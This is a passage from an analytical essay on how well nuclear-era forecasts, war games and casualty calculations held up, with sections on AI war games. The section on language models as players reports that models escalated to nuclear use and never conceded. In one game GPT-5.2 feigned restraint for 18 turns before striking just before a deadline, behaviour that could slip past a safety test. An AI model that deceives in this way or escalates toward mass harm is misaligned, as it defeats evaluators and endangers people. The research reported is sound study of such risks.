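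The review recommended that each year's estimate include a comparison with every projection from the previous ten years, because small annual corrections could hide a persistent error if analysts compared the estimate only with last year's. For example, in 1972 analysts expected a new Soviet heavy bomber in 1978, and they kept postponing the date until the aircraft appeared in 1988.

### How many countries would have the bomb

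In February 1963 McNamara told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel, and noted that some had much stronger motives than others. A month later Kennedy warned at a press conference that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but he didn't mention the differences in motive. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built a bomb, but only China and, by most accounts, Israel did so within ten years of McNamara's estimate. Nine states now have nuclear weapons.

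Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of proliferation forecasts. Forecasters had named every country that eventually built nuclear weapons, but the weapons generally spread more slowly than most experts expected. Independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies, especially before 1965. Countries sometimes moved faster than expected. In 1962, American analysts thought China's first test might come several years after 1963, but it came in 1964.

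Correctly naming a country that later built the bomb is less impressive when the forecast also named many others. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton suggested that eight more countries could have the bomb by 1985 and another sixteen by 1995, although he allowed that arms control might prevent this. Of those 24 countries, only Pakistan and South Africa ever built one. The US National Intelligence Estimate of the same year did much better. It named only India as able to go nuclear within the next several years, and India tested a device in 1974.

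The forecasters' most common mistake was to treat the ability to build a bomb as a sign that a country would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability had yet "resisted the temptation". But Canada had not built a bomb, although Beaton and a colleague dated its ability to do so to 1957. They found that public feeling there was hostile to the idea. A country needs reactors, engineers and money to make a nuclear weapon, so a list of countries that have them will include nearly all the future nuclear powers, along with many countries that prefer to rely on an ally or have no enemy that would justify the expense.

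The missile gap came partly from the same mistake, since the analysts began with what Soviet factories could produce. In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense told Congress that the agencies now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. Senators suspected that the method had been changed to make the gap disappear. The new approach was better in principle, but intentions are harder to observe than factories. A few years later the agencies misjudged Soviet intentions and forecast too few missiles.

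In *The Oracles of Proliferation*, the French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2011) attributes the problem partly to the word "proliferation". The word comes from biology, where it describes cells that multiply by themselves, and Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in 1961. Pelopidas argues that the metaphor makes the spread of weapons look automatic and leaves out political decisions. It also encourages experts to remember the countries that unexpectedly built a bomb and forget the larger number that surprised them by not doing so. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, American intelligence stayed suspicious long after inspectors had finished their work.

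Pelopidas is convincing about the forgotten cases, which any fair count of past forecasts has to include. His claim about the metaphor is weaker, because forecasts were already gloomy before the word caught on. Healey's was one example, and in the same year the National Planning Association, an American research group, concluded that twelve countries could produce a few plutonium bombs within five years.

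### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A defender of Kennedy's warning can reply that it did not come true because people acted on it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised to accept inspections and not to acquire such weapons, and countries that already had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament. If fear of a world with 25 nuclear powers helped to produce the treaty, and the treaty kept the number down, the warning was a self-defeating forecast.

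There is some evidence for this. McNamara's memorandum compared how far nuclear weapons would spread with and without a test ban, so the forecast was part of an argument for an agreement from the start. Several countries on the forecasters' lists signed the treaty, including Sweden, which had worked seriously towards a bomb and gave up around the same time.

But the forecasts already looked too high before the treaty existed. By 1968, halfway through the decade McNamara's forecast covered, China was the only new country to have tested a bomb, though Israel had probably built one in secret. Many of the countries on the lists had shown little interest in the bomb. In 1962 Beaton and his colleague described Canada, India, Italy and Japan as non-nuclear in mood. Yusuf also attributes much of the restraint to the superpowers' promises to protect their allies. India, Israel and Pakistan, which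 all built bombs, never joined the treaty, so some of its apparent success may be because the countries most willing to sign were those that didn't want the bomb. The treaty probably stopped or delayed a few countries, but it is much less likely to have kept fifteen from building a bomb.

Anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the disaster. One way to test such a claim is to look at what was happening before anyone acted on the warning. In the late 1960s the agencies said the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for shooting down missiles. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed to strict limits on such defences, and only the system around Moscow remained. The forecast was doubtful even without the treaty, because improved Soviet systems had been slower to develop than expected, according to an internal review from before the treaty that the CIA has released.

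Another way is to look at places the remedy did not reach. If the treaty was all that held back a rush for nuclear weapons, most capable countries outside it should have built them. A forecaster can make these tests easier by saying in advance what will happen if nobody acts and which early signs should appear. For nuclear weapons, the signs might be a secret reactor, a plant for separating plutonium or a budget for a test site. If the signs never appear, the forecaster can't credit the remedy with preventing the predicted outcome.

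Warnings can also help bring about what they predict. Garthoff complains that American estimators almost never considered that Soviet plans might be partly a reaction to American ones. After Sputnik the United States sped up about a dozen weapons programmes, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union then built enough to catch up. It might have done so anyway, but when an estimate leads one side to arm, the other side may build more weapons in response.

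### Claims about China's AI

Claims about how close China's AI is to America's are used similarly in politics today, and some of the people who make them also have something to gain. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and in the same submission asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted material. That June David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, put China's lag at perhaps three to six months. People also often cite a short lag as a reason not to slow down, as in the AI 2027 story.

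Outsiders can check these claims far better than anyone could check the missile gap in 1957. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models on an index that combines many tests, and found that the Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them behind the best American ones. A government body has an interest in that result, but others can repeat tests on published models.

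These measurements cover only the models that companies release. If American companies keep more of their best work private than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider than the public one, and narrower if the reverse is true. Developers can also train a model to do well on familiar tests.

The Chinese government's intentions can't be inferred from a lag in months. A country could be seven months behind whether it is racing towards superintelligence or its companies are competing to sell useful software. Someone who believes in a secret crash programme could use Inlow's method to work out how many chips, how much electricity and how many buildings it would need, and then look for them. Satellites can photograph large data centres, but the images can't show what the computers inside are doing.

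## War games and crisis simulations

Satellite photographs let American analysts count Soviet missiles but could not show what a leader would do in a crisis. War games, in which people play the decision-makers in a hypothetical conflict, were one way to study this. Armed forces already used them to prepare for battle. The US Naval War College played out a Pacific war with Japan in the years before the real one, and Admiral Chester Nimitz later remarked that only the kamikaze attacks had surprised him, according to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024). The Navy could compare its games with the war that followed, but games about nuclear war could not be checked this way because no such war took place.

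### RAND's two Cold War Games

In the mid-1950s, two RAND departments built rival games, both called the Cold War Game. Emery reconstructs them from RAND's archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*.

The first games came from the mathematicians, including Olaf Helmer. He hoped to predict where a set American strategy would lead by having one player follow it while the others reacted as real countries would. The game needed fixed rules so that people could play it repeatedly. The players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, organise strikes, overthrow governments and fight conventional or atomic wars. Helmer wanted experts to use their judgement only in setting up the game. He thought of a player as "something like an analogue computer", which received information and produced decisions.

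Under the rules, the target of a hydrogen bomb attack lost 50 percent of its capital and 30 percent of its population if the attacker had not been hit that year and the target had not been hit the year before. Otherwise it lost 30 percent of its capital and 15 percent of its population. At the heaviest level of attack, the target always lost 60 percent of its capital and 40 percent of its population. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened by bombing each other, and the player running an invented Middle Eastern power then occupied both. The final round simulated about two years and ended in atomic war.

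RAND's social scientists thought this was ridiculous. Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and their colleagues designed a game with almost no fixed limits on what a government could do. Teams of specialists played the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. They submitted written moves to referees, who could reject anything a real government couldn't do and could leak a secret move to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controlled, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of important people.

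They played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two lasted only a few days each, but the last occupied thirteen people, including three senior diplomats, almost full-time for a month. None of the rounds escalated to the use of nuclear weapons.

Emery thinks realism explains the difference. The mathematicians' players saw only known losses on a board, while the social scientists' game engaged players' emotions, and with them their moral intuitions, even though nobody argued in moral terms. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, recalled that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to make the decisions.

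A simpler explanation is that the two games had different rules. In the mathematicians' game, a country that struck first halved the share of its own people that the enemy could kill in reply that year, except at the heaviest level of attack. In the social scientists' game, the Soviet and European teams had to act as they thought the real governments would. No real government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so this was close to an instruction to show restraint. Emery acknowledges that the mathematicians' players may not have taken their game seriously, or may have been testing its limits. He also accepts that self-interest could explain the social scientists' caution, but argues that it should then have restrained the players in both games. That argument holds only if nuclear war was equally bad for players in both games.

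Four rounds is also a small sample. If each round had a 20 percent chance of going nuclear, all four would still end without nuclear use about 41 percent of the time.

Goldhamer wanted the players of his game to argue about their moves, because he expected the discussion to be more useful than the result. He never claimed that the game could test strategies quickly. He and Speier thought one of its greatest benefits was teaching players about the pressure and uncertainty of making foreign policy. It also produced some ideas. When the Soviet team adopted a peaceful policy, the NATO countries began to quarrel, and the players worked out conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons with its allies.

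Robert Specht, another RAND mathematician, had already pointed out that a realistic game quickly becomes too complicated to repeat, while a game simple enough to repeat leaves out much of the world. RAND's mathematicians moved on to computer games, and the social scientists' version spread to universities and the government.

### Twenty-six games and two nuclear wars

Davison took the game to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it. Bloomfield's first version, in 1958 and 1959, began with the collapse of the Polish government. When researchers asked 77 participants in these games about their emotional involvement, 50 described it as extreme or intense.

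In the records of such games, many of them once secret, senior officials explain why they would or would not use nuclear weapons. Historians rarely have such explanations. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined 26 American games played between 1958 and 1972. Players used nuclear weapons in only two, both times when American troops were facing serious defeat, and the participants regretted the decision afterwards.

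Pauly also recorded the reasons players gave for holding back. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, summarises the counts.

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
| No practical military use | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

Fear of retaliation was the only reason given in five of the games. These records give little support to the view, held by many scholars, that a moral taboo has helped prevent nuclear war. But people do not always state their real reasons, particularly in a profession that treated moral arguments as amateurish, so the table is better evidence of what officials were willing to say than of what restrained them.

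Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. He also points out that restraint is interesting only if a game gave players some reason to use nuclear weapons. Pauly's online appendix describes the scenario of one game only as a crisis in Poland. If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stood by, it is unsurprising that the players did too. Another game in the collection is much more informative, because its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, and the American team still saw no way that using them would stop further attacks.

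The players knew that nobody would die, which should have made them more willing to use nuclear weapons than in reality. But they were playing in front of colleagues and superiors, who might have taken an official less seriously after he chose to destroy Moscow. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in games designed by Thomas Schelling, said during the Cuban missile crisis that the crisis showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". He was well placed to compare them, although he was only one player.

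### SIGMA and the war in Vietnam

The SIGMA war games came closest to predicting a war. The Pentagon ran ten of them between 1962 and 1967, mostly about Vietnam. The two 1964 games had unusually senior players, including national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, CIA director John McCone, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. Less senior officers and civilians met every day for two weeks and sent recommendations to the senior players, who met less often. A control team of regional and military experts decided what each move achieved.

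In *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, Schneider and Ganz (2024) report that the results barely changed from one game to the next. The American team bombed North Vietnam, the North kept fighting, and the United States got stuck in a long war that was unpopular at home. After the first game, in 1962, the team playing the communists said it had been trying to win even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to be trying not to lose.

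Some of the predictions were very accurate. The Hoover Institution notes that American marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965 in the games and on 8 March in reality. A major bombing campaign began in early spring 1965 in the games, and the real one began on 2 March. Another correct prediction was that the United States would eventually send more than 500,000 troops.

The dates are less impressive because several players were helping to plan the actual war and knew roughly what they would do next. The prediction that bombing would fail was more valuable, but it came largely from the control team, which decided how much the bombing hurt North Vietnam and how Hanoi responded. In SIGMA, officials worked through the consequences of what some well-informed experts already believed. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower. He was wrong about Vietnam but right that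 the method had a weakness, since a game can't test whether bombing will fail if the people running it have already decided that it will.

It had little effect on policy. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson. Pauly told the Harvard Political Review that Johnson preferred informal Tuesday lunches to the official system of advice. Bundy and McNamara attended those lunches and knew about the games, but both dismissed the games. McNamara thought they overemphasised human emotions at the expense of rational calculations of damage.

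A few officials did take notice. McCone and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, lost confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball wrote to his boss asking why the government was considering air attacks on the North when a recent war game had shown that they would not work. But the games could not settle whether the United States should defend South Vietnam at all. An official who thought defeat was unacceptable and had no better plan could believe everything in the reports and still choose to bomb.

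### Proud Prophet

In 1983 an American war game called Proud Prophet ended in a full nuclear exchange. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) quotes the game's last message: "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." The network, a group that works on European security, says the game shocked its participants and helped move American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled.

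The game's result is easier to establish than its influence. Officials' thinking about escalation can change gradually for many reasons, so a change that follows a game is weak evidence that the game caused it. Stronger evidence would be a document like Ball's letter, in which an official cites a particular game as the reason to change a particular plan. There is more specific evidence of influence for the film *WarGames*, released the same year, in which a teenager accidentally hacks into the American nuclear command system. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports that the film inspired President Reagan to order a review of computer vulnerabilities in that system, and that a national security directive followed in 1984.

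Even if Proud Prophet did change minds, it was only one game. It showed that a group of informed people trying to manage a crisis could end up in a nuclear war, but not how often that would happen or whether different players would have stopped.

### From single games to experiments

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in an interview with the institution that most Pentagon games are still played only once, or once a year. Records of the games have also become worse since the 1960s, when stenographers took down what players said. Modern reports are summaries written for whoever paid for the game, and they tend to omit anything embarrassing.

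In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) make similar complaints about games that are supposed to be scientific. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Most of the games they reviewed had too few runs, no proper control group and no adequate measure of whether the results could be due to chance. They add that games encourage players to act, when a real leader could often wait.

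*Hacking Nuclear Stability* describes a game designed to answer these objections. Over three years, 580 people played it in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear power. The researchers randomly assigned each team one of four situations.

| | Own nuclear command system is secure | Own nuclear command system is vulnerable to hacking |
|---|---|---|
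| **No way into the enemy's system** | Control group | Vulnerability only |
| **Has a way into the enemy's system** | Advantage only | Both |

Everything else stayed the same, so a consistent difference between the groups would suggest that the hacking caused it. Many scholars had predicted that a country afraid of losing control of its weapons would use them early. Schneider and colleagues found no such immediate effect. Teams that could hack the enemy took the greatest risks, because they became overconfident and attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively. Teams vulnerable to hacking tended to let lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems launch weapons, which makes an accidental war more likely.

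The study had about 29 teams per situation, if the groups were equal in size, which makes it far better evidence about the effect of hacking than one dramatic game would be. It doesn't show how likely nuclear war is, because the number of teams that used nuclear weapons would presumably have changed if the designers had written a milder or more desperate crisis. That choice affects the comparison between groups less, much as errors that applied to all of RAND's bomber bases had less effect on its comparison of them.

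Repeated games also show that results depend on who is playing. When Schneider's group ran the same game with NATO officers and with South American officers, the South Americans were more likely to attack the enemy's nuclear forces early. She suggests this was because they had not spent fifty years hearing about nuclear stability. Researchers disagree about whether seniority matters. Pauly found that senior officials were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than less elite players, while Schneider finds that undergraduates play much like experienced officials on broad questions of strategy.

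### Games about AI

People have also played out AI crises in war games. AI 2027 drew on such games, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, has run one about an AI arms race. These games can help show how officials and executives behave when they get an ambiguous warning and a rival is close behind, which no computer test can show.

Such games provide much less evidence about whether an AI would turn against its makers. The organisers have to decide how capable the AI is and what goals it has, just as SIGMA's control team decided what bombing achieved. If the AI takes over in nine games out of ten, that may only mean that the organisers gave it the motive and the means. The AI 2027 exercises also can't count as independent support for the scenario, because they were used to write it.

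Schneider's group has run a larger game about AI weapons in a crisis between the United States and China, with about 300 players so far. In her preliminary account, players generally did not trust the AI. They wanted its help but insisted on some human control, even if that made the weapon less effective. This is only mild evidence against stories in which people hand over power without much thought, because a new weapon in a sudden crisis is hard to trust, whereas the AI in AI 2027 gains power over several years by being useful.

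Schneider's group also had language models play the game, and most of them chose human control as well.

### Language models as players

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) pitted three language models against one another in simulated nuclear crises: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons aimed at military targets.

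Each model led one of two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. At nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would push an action further up the ladder, and only the side responsible would know it was an accident.

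| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic nuclear threat | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 games, so the last column represents one all-out attack by Gemini and two by GPT-5.2. Gemini chose its attack, while GPT-5.2 had selected less extreme actions that accidents turned into all-out war. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. When one side took a nuclear action, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

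GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just before time ran out. The model might have passed a safety test that had no deadline. However, the games with deadlines also had different and often more desperate scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

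The rules favoured escalation. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Threatening to destroy the enemy's cities had little effect on territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one to make their threats effective. The score counted land and military forces but not civilian deaths. The models had access to changes in territory but not to the numbers attached to each option.

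The instructions also gave players reasons to escalate. In one scenario, players were told that backing down would make allies defect. In another, they were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. A human player who believed all this might well have launched too. As in the RAND mathematicians' game seventy years earlier, a player could gain from a nuclear war without facing most of its terrible consequences.

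Payne replies, rightly, that the rules can't explain everything, because the models behaved very differently under the same rules. In the only game without tactical nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. Payne also cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in the same US–China crisis game.

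The models' aggression may come from their training data. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) point out that the published literature on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, and contains far less about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they keep their doubts private. A model trained on public texts would learn the exaggeration. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between language models provide information about the models but very little about people.

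League and Dawson suspect that the design of Payne's game explains its results. They set up a border crisis between two nuclear powers, both played by AI, and let the players choose their own goals and write their own moves. The two sides avoided war, though they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still found a way out of the crisis. The players used nuclear weapons only after that side was also told to settle the dispute on its own terms. The game differed from Payne's in two ways, open goals and no menu of moves, and League and Dawson can't tell which one mattered. They also ran each version only a few times.

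Other results also vary with the set-up. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested will decide when the question is presented as a move in an academic game. It gives every model the same nine rounds of history and changes only the language of the prompt, which is a much cleaner comparison than having different models play each other in different crises.

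Language models solve the old problem of small samples, since researchers can run hundreds of games in a few hours. But running the same model many times also repeats its biases. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Models may also reproduce the historical record when they appear to be making decisions. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened.

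These games have one advantage over RAND's as evidence, which is that they test the system whose behaviour is in question. RAND had to use mathematicians as poor substitutes for Khrushchev, whereas a language model's moves are direct evidence of what that model does when given those instructions. It is uncertain whether the results carry over to real use, where the instructions, the information and the people checking the output would all be different, and a newer model would probably have replaced the one tested.

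League and Dawson propose an experiment to distinguish between the explanations, which they estimate would need a few hundred runs. It would use one version of one model and one crisis, varying only whether the players choose their own goals and whether they pick moves from a menu. If nuclear use appears mainly when a player has been assigned a goal, then Payne's 95 percent figure largely reflects the design of his game. That would be only partly reassuring, because people who use AI systems normally give them goals.

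## Calculations of blast, fire, casualties and nuclear winter

War games can show how people come to use nuclear weapons, but not what the weapons would do to a country. Physicists could study those effects more directly, using weapons tests and surveys of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so their work had a firmer basis than most of the study of nuclear war. Some of the results were still wrong by large factors, often because the analysts had left something out.

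### Estimating the dead

An estimate begins with assumptions about the targets, the number of warheads, their yield (explosive power, expressed in thousands or millions of tons of TNT) and the height at which they explode. A burst high in the air spreads blast damage over the widest area. If the fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil, which falls back as radioactive fallout.

The evidence on blast and burns comes mainly from Hiroshima. *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986) describes the standard government method. Analysts know what share of people died at each distance from the Hiroshima bomb, and they can calculate the peak overpressure at that distance (the sudden rise in air pressure as the shock wave passes). They assume that the same overpressure from a bigger bomb would kill the same share of people.

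The distance at which a bomb produces a given overpressure grows with the cube root of its yield. A one-megaton bomb is about 67 times as powerful as the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb, and the cube root of 67 is about 4, so each damage ring is about four times as wide as it was at Hiroshima. The radius of the burnt-out zone grows from about 2 km to about 8 km. Analysts then lay the rings over a census map, multiply the number of people in each ring by its death rate, and add up the results.

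Fallout takes more steps to calculate. *Limited Nuclear War* (Drell and von Hippel, 1976) describes a one-megaton explosion near the ground, whose rising fireball carries thousands of tons of soil and rock to a height of about eight miles. An average particle might take eight hours to come down, so a 20-mile-an-hour wind would carry it about 160 miles. The radiation weakens roughly sixteenfold for every tenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If a place is receiving 250 rems an hour ten hours after the explosion (a rem is a unit of radiation's biological effect), it will receive about 15 an hour after four days and one an hour after forty days. The Pentagon assumed that a dose of 450 rems within a few days would kill half the people who received it.

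Shelter divides the radiation dose by a "protection factor", which is about 3 for the ground floor of a house and 20 or more for a good basement. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report to Congress, gives the example of fallout that delivers 60 rems an hour outdoors. A person who spent ten hours outside would receive 600 rems and almost certainly die, while someone in a basement with a factor of 20 would receive 30 rems in the same time. If the fallout were ten times heavier, the person in the basement would receive 300 rems in ten hours and the dose would keep rising, so the basement would no longer save lives.

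### The dispute over a limited attack

In early 1974 James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, wanted more options for limited nuclear war, including weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. He argued that an attack on military targets might cause relatively few civilian casualties. On 4 March a Senate subcommittee asked him how many he meant, and he replied, "15,000, 20,000, 25,000". According to Daugherty and colleagues, he never explained where these numbers came from.

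In September he returned with computer calculations that estimated about 800,000 deaths from an attack on the missile silos. The senators were still sceptical and asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, to have outside experts check the work. Jerome Wiesner, the president of MIT, chaired the panel, and the physicist Sidney Drell was a member. The Pentagon answered the panel's criticisms in July 1975 with new estimates.

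| Date of estimate | Assumed Soviet attack | American deaths | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1974 | Limited attack on military targets | 15,000–25,000 | not stated |
| September 1974 | One 1-megaton warhead on each of 1,054 silos | about 800,000 | not stated |
| July 1975 | Two 550-kiloton warheads on each silo | 5.6 million | 42% |
| July 1975 | Two 3-megaton warheads on each silo | 18.3 million | 80% |
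| July 1975 | Two 1-megaton warheads on each silo, plus bomber and submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57% |

The panel had challenged several of the Pentagon's assumptions. The Pentagon had assumed that the warheads would explode in the air, although surface bursts, which need less precise aim, could cause four times as many deaths from fallout. It had also assumed that about 60 percent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area and that people would stay sheltered for 30 days. The panel doubted that people knew where the shelters were or that anyone had stocked them. Halving the protection factors raised the estimated number of deaths by more than 50 percent.

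Casualty estimates depended as much on the wind as on the shelters. In one of the Pentagon's attack scenarios, typical March winds caused three times as many casualties as typical June winds. Drell and von Hippel mapped the fallout from a hypothetical attack on the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, with two one-megaton surface bursts on each silo. The zone where fallout would kill people indoors reached the Illinois-Indiana border in a 20-mile-an-hour wind and Virginia in a 60-mile-an-hour wind. The new estimates of July 1975 used March winds where the earlier ones had used August winds, so part of the increase came from the change in season.

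The panel's best question was how many missiles the attack would destroy. The Pentagon had calculated a low death toll for an attack that, in the panel's words, was "evidently not designed to maximize destruction" of American missiles, and Moscow would have had little reason to launch it. The attacks that did serious damage to the missiles would have killed millions. Even the heaviest would have left the United States with more than 200 missiles, along with its submarines at sea and surviving bombers.

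Schlesinger's first figures had policy credibility because of his office, and they lost it once senators could see the assumptions behind them. The Senate committee later said the review had led to "substantially improved analyses" by the Pentagon. The review did not stop the weapons programmes, which were still in the defence budget when Drell and von Hippel wrote in late 1976. Officials could accept the higher death estimates and still argue that more accurate missiles would make American threats more believable.

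The revised figures still varied widely. The Office of Technology Assessment found that government studies from 1974 to 1978 put deaths from an attack on the silos at between 2 million and 20 million. It declined to choose a best estimate, but said that figures below about 8 to 10 million required quite optimistic assumptions. In 1986 Daugherty and colleagues calculated 13 to 34 million deaths from a larger attack that included bases and command posts. Analysts agreed about most of the physics, so the range came largely from different assumptions about the weather, the attack and what frightened people would do. None of these totals included deaths from hunger, disease or the collapse of services, the same gap that Rudolf Peierls had found in Kahn's recovery times.

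### The bomb that was too powerful

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a new type of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Physicists had underestimated its yield. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American test.

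The fuel was a lithium compound in which about 40 percent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. The designers had not realised how much the rest, lithium-7, would contribute. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains that neutrons turned the lithium-7 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that releases a great deal of energy when it fuses. The designers' range of about one megaton covered only the uncertainties they knew about. Rerunning the calculation with slightly different values would not have revealed a reaction that it left out.

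Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles downwind. One member of the boat's crew died. People at the southern end of Rongelap Atoll, 100 miles away, suffered severe radiation effects. Drell and von Hippel write that the dose at the northern end would almost surely have killed them.

The accident made the danger of fallout far more credible than any calculation had. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Measurements of the fallout also gave analysts a real pattern to work from. The designers learned of their mistake within moments because they could test the bomb.

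### The fires that planners left out

American nuclear war planners made a longer-lasting mistake by counting only blast damage for more than half a century, although fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima. In *Whole World on Fire*, Eden (2003), a historian at Stanford, traces this habit to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing in the Second World War, which required exact knowledge of how explosions damage buildings. Blast experts then designed the nuclear tests, improved the formulas and trained their successors. In a famous 1953 test, the organisers made a house highly resistant to fire so that they could photograph what the blast did to it.

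Some people inside the government saw early that damage estimates should include fire. Declassified documents in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) show that in a 1952 RAND study, Bernard Brodie, Charles Hitch and Ernst Plesset predicted that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm out to four miles. Their findings reached President Truman. In 1960, when the military drew up its first unified plan for nuclear war, the White House science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, complained to President Eisenhower that it used blast as the only measure of damage. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, made the same complaint. In June 1961 the planning staff concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur" and continued to leave them out of its damage estimates.

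The staff had some reason to call fires unpredictable, since they depend on weather, building materials and luck. But leaving fire out of the calculations meant assuming it would do no damage, which was almost certainly wrong. As a result, the planners assigned more weapons to each target than they needed and underestimated civilian deaths. Eden argues in *City on Fire* (2004) that counting blast alone let them demand a far larger arsenal than necessary.

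Counting deaths from fire could raise casualty estimates substantially. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued in the 1980s that the fires from a megaton explosion over a city would merge so fast that people near the middle could not escape. Daugherty and colleagues used this idea to build a "conflagration" model, in which nearly everyone within a fire zone 8 to 15 km in radius dies, except near the edge. For attacks with about 100 one-megaton warheads, the model gave 1.5 to 4 times as many deaths as the overpressure model. They called it plausible but unproven, and nobody has data from a fire of that kind.

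Harold Brode, a physicist who had spent decades studying blast, and Richard Small argued in 1983 that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. The Pentagon paid for the research, and Brode's method came close to entering the war plans. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the work. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden, because it only added to the damage. Blast alone already met the planners' requirements, so they saw no need for a better estimate of fire.

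Zimmerman (2005), in *Whole World on Fire*, a review of Eden's book in Physics Today, accused her of inventing a conspiracy. He pointed out that nobody could reliably calculate mass fires until the 1980s, and blamed overwork, secrecy and inertia. Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, defended the book but also doubted that there had been a conspiracy. Eden's main explanation does not require a conspiracy, because an organisation that funds only the work it already does well will learn little about anything else. Zimmerman is right that reliable methods did not exist, but this was partly because the military had spent its money on blast research.

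### From burning cities to famine

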